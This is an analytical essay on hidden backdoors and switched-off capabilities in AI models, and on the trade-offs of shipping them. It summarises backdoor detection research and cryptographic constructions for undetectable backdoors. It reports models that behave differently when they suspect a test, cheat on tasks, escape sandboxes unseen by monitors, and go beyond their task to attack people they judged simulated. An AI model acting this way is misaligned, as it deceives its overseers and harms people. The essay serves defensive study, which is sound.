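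*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the scanner's results. The scanner found 36 of 41 models poisoned with backdoors that always produce the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also worked on most of six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

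Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. Even with a false-alarm rate of 20%, a scanner would pass 13 clean models in a row about 5% of the time. The false-alarm rate matters for a website that hosts thousands of models, most of them probably clean. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor and the false-alarm rate is 1%, scanning 1,000 models would produce about ten false alarms and at most one correct detection.

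The scanner's premise also fails for some backdoors, because a trigger based on a topic or tone leaves no exact phrase for the model to repeat. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the premise on a backdoor triggered by an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote freely was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have triggered it.

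Other researchers look for the trigger in the weights without running the model. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) correctly identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. It found none of 16 after the attacker stopped changing the part of the network that the method scans and filled it with misleading material. In the eight cases where this material was random noise, the backdoor still worked every time.

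A scan can also miss a backdoor by looking for the wrong kind of internal signal. The makers of the language model Gaperon-8B openly planted a harmless backdoor that switches its output from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that detectors of the model's internal language classified the text as English in most of the later layers. A search for signs of French in those layers would have missed the backdoor.

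*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compares a range of methods on the same set of backdoors, including one designed to evade detection. Some methods could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed what the backdoor was. A flag may be enough for a customer to reject a model, but not for a developer that wants to repair it or a regulator that wants to know who planted the backdoor.

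### Models that suspect a test

Behavioural tests rely on a model acting the same way during an audit as it does with customers. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts.

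A model that considers whether it is being tested hasn't necessarily changed its behaviour, but a clean result becomes harder to interpret. Suppose an auditor sees no bad behaviour in 1,000 runs. If the runs represent normal use, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.3%. If the auditor counts only the 4% of runs in which the model showed no suspicion, 40 remain, and the auditor can rule out only rates above about 7%. Even those 40 may not be safe to count, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

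Some evidence suggests that suspicion of being tested affects a model's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. Adding one line saying the task was part of a benchmark cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and the added line was an unusually obvious announcement.

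Anthropic has also looked inside its models for signs that they are aware of being tested. In 43% of the transcripts from its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, internal signals linked this awareness to a choice the model made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that outsiders most need to know how much the awareness changed behaviour and in which direction, which these figures don't show.

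Bad behaviour in a test remains informative. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines the incident in which Mythos 5 went beyond its task during AISI's tests. The model often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought it was in a simulation.

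Whether a model detects a test matters much less for some kinds of dormant capability. Detecting a test cannot restore a module the developer has deleted or change a file hash. The problem mainly affects capabilities that remain in the weights and go unused only because the model refuses or performs poorly. Fine-tuning the model to perform at its best can help in those cases, as it did in the sandbagging game.

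Monitoring a model after release is another check, but it has weakened too. In a simulated sandbox with weak protection, AISI used a monitor that could see a model's actions but not its reasoning. With its safeguards off, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 refused the task in 64% of runs. When it did try to escape, it succeeded without triggering an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that some of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than they expected.

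### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Better scanners will not detect every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious developer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will detect. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. In the paper's example, a bank pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to make tiny changes to any application, perhaps to the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves it.

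One of their constructions works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. Only someone with the secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature. The developer adds a signature checker that overrides the classifier's normal answer when part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. An auditor who can only send inputs will never find one that triggers the override, because that would require forging a signature.

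The signature-based backdoor requires only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. An auditor with the weights might notice the signature checker, since it isn't hidden, but still couldn't trigger the backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also showed how to rebuild any neural network with one extra layer so that it gives the same answers but further training by gradient descent doesn't change it. Fine-tuning would not remove a backdoor from such a network, although its failure to change would itself look suspicious.

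Their other main construction hides a backdoor even from an auditor who has all the weights and the training data, but it applies to a much narrower class of models. One example is a network with a single hidden layer that uses random Fourier features. It classifies an input *x* by the sign of a sum:

h(x) = sign(Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)))

The gᵢ and bᵢ are random numbers fixed at the start, and training sets only the weights wᵢ. The malicious developer follows the correct training procedure on the correct data but secretly chooses the random numbers so that adding the secret key to any input shifts each gᵢ · x by a whole number plus about one half. Since cos(2π(a + ½)) = −cos(2πa), every term changes sign, and so does the answer.

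Telling these numbers from ordinary random ones is as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same problems. A similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, a simple and common type of unit, relies on the difficulty of finding a sparse pattern in noisy data. Neither proof covers large language models, which have many layers and change all their weights during training. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues left open whether such a backdoor could survive further gradient descent.

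These assumptions are conjectures that advances in complexity theory could overturn. A proof that P = NP would refute all of them, because every problem whose solutions are easy to check would then be solvable in polynomial time. Faster algorithms for hard problems would not necessarily do so. For example, none of the results depends on the logic problem 3-SAT taking exponential time. If an algorithm solved 3-SAT in less than exponential time but more than any polynomial, the theorems would still hold, though a developer might need longer keys.

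### Blocking and removing backdoors

An auditor who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor may still notice when someone uses it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a game. The attacker chooses a function that answers yes or no, then receives a randomly chosen input as the trigger. The attacker then makes a second function that gives the opposite answer on the trigger but differs from the original on at most a small fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either the original function with an ordinary input or the altered function with the trigger, and must tell which.

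With unlimited computing power, the defender can sample some of the function's answers, use them to predict the answer to the suspicious input, and repeat this many times. If most of the predictions disagree with the function's actual answer, the input is probably a trigger. The best achievable confidence is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) × ε))

where Θ hides a constant factor. VC(F), the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers. Defence therefore works when the functions are simple enough and the backdoor changes few enough answers. If VC(F) is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a billion, the product is one in a million. If it affects one input in 1,000, the product is 1 and the defender may do no better than guessing.

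Real defenders have limited computing power. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently, and for decision trees of moderate size if all inputs are equally likely. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for polynomial-size circuits, which include most practical computations. Large neural networks can imitate such circuits, so an efficient defence that works for every possible network probably doesn't exist.

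The positive results also depend on the trigger being random. An attacker who could choose the trigger could build two functions that look equally normal, and the defender would have no way to tell which was the original. A spy who wants a model to respond to one particular name chooses the trigger, so the positive results would not cover that attack.

Experiments on specific models have been more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes simple detectors that use a model's internal signals to predict when a planted backdoor is about to take effect. They scored above 99% on a measure of how reliably a detector ranks triggered cases above ordinary ones. But the researchers had planted these backdoors themselves, and an attacker who knew about the detector might be able to train a model to evade it.

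Another approach removes a backdoor without looking for it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. They illustrate it with a program P that adds and subtracts whole numbers on a fixed cycle, as on a clock, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. Instead of asking P for x + y, the user picks a random number u and calculates

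(x + u) + (y − u)

with three calls to P. The random number cancels out, so the answer is still x + y. Each call has at most about a 15% chance of error, so all three are correct at least 55% of the time. Repeating the calculation with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. An attacker who has corrupted P's answer for one particular x and y gains nothing, because the user never asks P that question directly.

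Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved that similar methods work for some machine learning models, using only questions and answers. The correct answers must be close to a linear function, a polynomial or a "Fourier-heavy" function (a class that includes shallow decision trees). The proofs assume nothing about how the attacker built the model. But nobody has shown that good answers to questions about chemistry or programming fit any of these patterns. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work in practice.

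The method may also fail on dormant capabilities, because it corrects a model whose answers are wrong on certain inputs. A model with a hidden virology skill may give correct answers once somebody unlocks it, so there would be no error to correct.

### A developer that cooperates

The undetectability theorems assume the worst case, in which a developer wants to deceive the auditor and keeps a secret key. A cooperative developer can hand over its keys, training data, code and records of random numbers, or let the auditor choose the random numbers. Letting the auditor choose them would defeat the backdoor in the network with random Fourier features, because that attack depends on tampering with the random numbers. The developer could also prove cryptographically that it followed the agreed training procedure, although Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues note that this takes considerably more computation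 than the training. Such a proof also helps only if the customer knows what procedure to ask for, and most customers buy a model because they lack that expertise.

A cooperative developer's undeclared features are mostly accidents, such as abilities that formed during training or flags a programmer forgot. An accident is very unlikely to produce a digital signature scheme. The auditing games suggest that these features can still be hard to find, but no theorem rules out finding them with more time, better tools and the developer's help.

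Cooperation helps less if an employee or outside attacker has planted a backdoor that the developer does not know about and has no key for. An honest developer could then pass every check of its declared features and still ship the backdoor. The auditor would have to examine who could change the training data, code and random numbers, much as an audit of a locked feature has to examine who could turn it on.

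The theorems matter more to a rival government that doesn't trust the developer at all. Even with the weights, the government's auditors could not treat a failed search as proof that a model has no backdoor. They could still verify that a declared module is missing from a particular set of files, and use hashes to check that those files are the ones in use.

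## The case for and against shipping dormant capabilities

Auditors can often confirm that a declared capability is off, but the developer still has to decide whether to ship it. That decision depends on how much the capability might be worth later and how much harm it could do if somebody turned it on without permission.

### What a provision has to save

On average, a provision pays for itself if

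C < p × S

where C is the cost of preparing one unit, p is the chance that the owner will later want the equipment, and S is how much the preparation saves when the owner installs it. If the Army filled about 12% of its empty Apache mountings, every dollar it spent solely on preparing for the radar had to save more than eight dollars whenever a radar went on. The Army could reasonably have expected a higher p in 1993. Much of the preparation also served other equipment, so only part of its cost belongs in C.

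A saving is also worth less the later it comes. The Dutch waited roughly 20 years for their radars. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a dollar saved 20 years from now is worth 55 cents today.

Page made this kind of calculation for a whole warship in *Flexibility in Early Stage Design of US Navy Ships* (2011). Page simulated changes of mission over the lives of two designs, a conventional ship and one that started with fewer capabilities but had room for more. On average, the flexible ship cost less to build and 9% less to modernise. The advantage shrank under some of the other assumptions Page tested, and it depends on missions changing often enough for the navy to use the extra room.

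### Adding the risk of a switch

With a dormant capability, the developer also has to count the chance of unauthorised activation, q, and the harm that would follow, H. Shipping it makes sense only if

C + (q × H) < p × S

S is the saving from turning on an existing capability instead of building it later. In an example with invented numbers, a developer ships a model with its virology module switched off. The module and the system for approving users cost $2 million. There is a 50% chance that approved laboratories will want the module, and having it ready would save $30 million compared with training a second model, so the expected saving is $15 million. Misuse would cause $1 billion of harm.

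| Form of release | Expected saving | Cost | Chance of misuse (q) | Expected harm | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, module switched off | $15m | $2m | 0.5% | $5m | +$8m |
| Open-weight, module switched off | $15m | $2m | 50% | $500m | −$487m |
| Open-weight, module deleted; developer hosts the full version for approved users | $15m | $2m | 1% | $10m | +$3m |

The first two rows differ only in q, which is higher for the open-weight model because anyone who downloads it can turn the module on. With these numbers, shipping the module stops making sense once q exceeds 1.3%. In practice H would probably be higher too, because the developer of a hosted model can cut off a user it notices misusing the module, while the developer of an open-weight model can't. The 1% in the last row accounts for the chance that someone steals the developer's copy or retrains the missing skill.

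The developer receives the saving, but most of the harm falls on other people. If fines and lost customers cost the developer only 1% of the harm, the open-weight release in the second row looks like an $8 million gain to the developer, even though it leaves society as a whole $487 million worse off. This is a reason not to leave the decision entirely to developers.

The risk also builds up over time. If the chance were 0.5% per year, a hosted module that stayed off for nine years, as long as Knight Capital's Power Peg did, would have a total risk of about 4.4%. The balance in the first row would fall from +$8 million to −$31 million. A developer should therefore delete a dormant feature once it no longer expects anyone to need it.

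The hardest number to estimate is q. The accidents at Knight and Rockstar aren't enough to estimate it from, because nobody knows how many similar features stayed off. The formula is most useful for working out how small q would have to be, and then asking whether anyone could show that it is.

### One model for many users

The main argument for accepting some risk is that the knowledge needed to make a vaccine overlaps with the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. Roland and colleagues point out that a developer that cannot treat users differently has to give such knowledge to all of them or none. They would ideally train a separate model for each kind of user, but this would cost too much for the largest models. Running many models is also inefficient if few people use some of them. A model with removable modules could serve all these users after a single training run. They argue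 that removing modules would also protect against jailbreaks better than refusals or classifiers do, because a jailbreak can't extract knowledge that the model doesn't have.

The developer still has to decide who gets which capability. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) begins with the question of which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A classifier cannot tell from the wording whether it comes from a vaccine researcher or from someone who wants a virus to evade the immune system, so any fixed rule will refuse some honest users or help some dangerous ones. An attacker can also split an obviously harmful request into a series of ordinary-looking questions (a decomposition attack). Because users can lie about their purpose in the chat, Wybitul proposes relying on credentials that are harder to fake.

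Under the proposal, experts would sort sensitive knowledge into categories and choose a check for each. In Wybitul's example from biology, basic knowledge is open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR require proof of identity, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. An identity check costs less than $2 per user. If an answer falls into a restricted category and the user lacks the credential, the system refuses and names the credential required. If the category is unclear, the system can log the exchange and hold the answer for review.

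Wybitul argues that honest users lose nothing if the developer asks for credentials only where it would otherwise have refused. This is right, but safety then depends on keeping credentials away from attackers, who may steal or buy them. Asking for credentials where models now answer freely does inconvenience honest users. Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. The share could be close to 100% for a virologist, but they would normally have to pass the check only once.

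The idea of vetting users is older than current models. *Structured access* (2022) considers a developer that doesn't want people to use its language model for medical diagnosis. The developer could remove medical text from the training data or turn away users who plan to diagnose patients. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that suppressing such knowledge broadly could hold back medicine and defensive research.

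A developer can also combine vetting with data filtering. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark that tests which biology questions a model refuses, recommends removing one class of content from the training data and opening another to verified scientists supervised by their institutions. It adds that nobody has systematically deployed this kind of verification for AI biosecurity. OpenAI and Anthropic have their own programmes, but a biologist approved by one company still has to apply to the other.

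The developer of a hosted model can also change access quickly, as Anthropic did when it withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026 and narrowed the biology restrictions in August.

### Least privilege and stolen weights

Since the 1970s, computer security specialists have recommended least privilege, which means giving each program and user only the permissions needed for the job. This limits the damage from a mistake and leaves fewer programs to examine afterward. A model that answers questions about tax returns doesn't need knowledge of virology, even in a module that is switched off, just as Knight's router didn't need Power Peg.

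Roland and colleagues cite the same principle in favour of modules, because each deployment would run only those it needs. A switched-off module satisfies the principle for a customer who can't reach it, but not for an administrator who can turn it on or an intruder who copies the file. The developer can reduce the administrator's power by requiring two people in different departments to approve turning the module on, but this doesn't stop an intruder from using a copied file.

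Theft of weights is therefore a serious objection, since a thief gets every dormant capability along with the active ones. Still, a developer that wants to serve any virologists has to store the virology capability somewhere, and a separate model for them would be just as useful to a thief. Dormancy adds more copies to protect. Suppose the public version runs on 10,000 machines and the approved version on 100. Storing the module on all of them gives an intruder about 100 times as many machines to steal it from. The developer can avoid this by loading the module only on the 100 machines that need it.

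### Mistaken refusals and identity checks

A developer can lose customers because of its safeguards. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its safeguards (Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026)). Anthropic has since reduced the number of mistaken refusals, and trusted access lets some of the users who are still affected avoid them. A removable module would not solve the problem, because legitimate users without access to it would still get poor answers.

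Wybitul acknowledges two problems with credentials. Linking a person's identity to their questions makes surveillance and leaks possible, and some countries don't issue the certificates a developer might require. Wybitul suggests logging methods that protect privacy, and manual approval for researchers who can't get a certificate. Manual approval would help, but it gives the developer's staff more discretion over who may do research.

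With Fable 5.1, Anthropic announced a system for businesses that keeps the data used to detect misuse in cloud storage that the customer controls. This would answer much of the privacy objection to Anthropic's 30-day retention rule, at least for large customers. An independent researcher with a personal account may have no such storage.

### The power to switch a capability off

Whoever can switch a capability on or off can do so for reasons other than safety. When Anthropic secretly weakened Fable 5's answers to some requests about AI development, critics included open-source researchers as well as safety experts who usually agree with the company, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic builds AI models, so limiting the help others get in building them could also protect its business, whatever its motive. Earlier in the year, developers had complained that unannounced changes to Claude Code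 made it worse.

Disclosure addresses part of this objection, because a customer who knows about a restriction can protest or buy from someone else. Governments can also use the switch, as the June withdrawal showed. Anthropic responded by asking for a durable, transparent process with rules that apply equally to all leading developers. Such rules would make arbitrary decisions harder, but a company or government would still make the decisions.

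Developers also have this power over models without dormant capabilities. A developer that trains a separate virology model chooses who may use it, and can withdraw any model it hosts. To give up the power, the developer has to remove the capability, as the US government did with GPS III, or give the weights away.

In a statement on open-weight models, Anthropic agrees that they give customers more control. It opposes banning them, but argues that they are potentially riskier than closed models because their developers have so little control over them. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells hosted models, but the experiments on removing refusals support it. The developer's power to switch off a dangerous capability also protects the public from customers who misuse it.

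### Other models catch up

Another objection is that restricting one model achieves little while other models keep improving. The security specialist Bruce Schneier makes this case in *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2026), written a week after the US government's order. He expects other leading models to be at most a few months behind Fable, and open models less than a year behind. He argues that a ban at best delays the problem briefly.

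Schneier also argues that a system's capability depends on more than its model. A harness (also called scaffolding) can combine several models and make up for a weaker one. He cites a company in Prague that used a smaller, cheaper model and a better harness to reproduce the few hacking abilities of Mythos that outsiders could check. The company did not match Mythos in general, but its result shows that people can still use other systems in place of a restricted model for some tasks.

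Epoch AI's measurements support Schneier's estimate of the delay. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on a general capability index. In October, the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months (*Open-weight models*).

In the formula, H should therefore include only the harm that an attacker couldn't have caused with other tools. If a capability would cause $1 billion of harm a year and an open-weight model matches it after six months, keeping it locked can prevent at most about $500 million. Unlocking a dormant capability does less damage once similar abilities are freely available, which weakens both the case for strict locks and the case against dormant capabilities.

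Schneier accepts that a delay could help if people used it to agree on what to do, though he sees no international body able to organise this. Network defenders can benefit from a delay without such an agreement. Those with early access to Mythos used the time to find and repair flaws in their own software. A six-month delay would help much less in biology. Anthropic worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years even in the best case.

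He argues against a government ban on a whole model, so his argument applies less directly to a restriction on one subject. A ban keeps the model from defenders as well as attackers, while trusted access can give defenders a head start.

### How far the Apache comparison goes

The comparison works best for a module that the developer deletes from the public model and keeps elsewhere, but it is misleading for a capability that remains in the model.

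The Army left the radar off some Apaches to save money, but a developer usually switches off a capability to prevent misuse, which saves no money.

To fill one helicopter's mounting, the Army had to buy a radar, ship it and have mechanics install it. Equipping the whole fleet would have meant doing this 531 times. A developer can enable a capability for every customer with one change to a hosted system. This speed makes a dormant capability more useful in an emergency, but it also means that one mistake can affect every customer at once. A thief could use a stolen radar to equip only one helicopter, but could add a stolen module to every copy of the matching model.

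A dormant capability probably has a shorter useful life in an AI model than in an Apache. An empty mounting on the helicopter could still take a radar 20 years later, but Anthropic released three versions of Fable in five months. A module trained with one version may not fit the next, so the developer would probably have to retrain it for each release. The value of a dormant capability in a model therefore depends on whether anyone will want it within months.

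An Apache without a radar could attack targets found by one that had it. Similarly, an AI agent that lacks a capability may be able to call a system that has it, and a harness can do this automatically. The Army planned for this sharing and equipped both helicopters for it, but an AI user can connect models from different companies without telling any of them, and each company sees only the work its own model does. Locking a capability in one model therefore doesn't reliably keep it from a user who can reach another model that has it.

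These differences mean that the Army's record can't be used to justify dormant capabilities in general.

### Separate models, later release and delivery on approval

Shipping a dormant capability is only one way to serve approved users. The table compares it with three alternatives.

| Approach | Main cost | What a thief of the public version gets | How quickly an approved user can start |
|---|---|---|---|
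| Dormant capability in every copy | Guarding every copy | The capability | Immediately |
| Separate models | Training and running each version | A model without the capability | Immediately, once the right model exists |
| Later release | Everyone waits, including defenders | Nothing, until release | After the delay |
| Module delivered on approval | Building the modules and guarding their files | A model that lacks the module | As soon as the developer loads the module |

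Separate models protect a capability well because the restricted version lacks it. Wybitul considers them impractical if a developer needs dozens of versions, but two or three may be practical. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes small, open, deliberately limited models for teaching, and tighter access as models become more capable. This suits students who don't need the strongest model, but it does less for a programmer who needs a very capable model without its hacking skills.

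Delaying the release is simple and gives the developer time to improve safeguards. The delay's value depends on how the developer and others use that time, and on how soon a competitor releases something similar. Delay also withholds the whole model because of one dangerous capability, unless the developer releases a restricted version in the meantime.

Delivering a module only on approval is the closest AI equivalent of buying a radar for an Apache already built to accept one. The developer keeps the flexibility of a single training run without putting the dangerous module in every copy of the model. The developer can also wait until a customer asks for the module and then build it as a LoRA adapter, which avoids paying for one that nobody wants. Nobody has yet shown that either kind of module works at the scale of leading models, so for those models this is still a proposal.

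The risk also depends heavily on whether the developer loads the module on its own servers or sends the customer the file. A developer that sends the file can't take it back, and an approved laboratory could leak it by accident. The gated downloads that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* allows for some of its more capable models carry the same risks.

Controls outside the model can reduce harm even after a capability escapes. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends that companies making DNA to order check their customers and screen the requested sequences, including by comparing separate orders. These checks apply whichever model a customer used, which partly answers Schneier's objection. However, suppliers do not all screen in the same way, and AI can redesign a sequence so that screening misses it.
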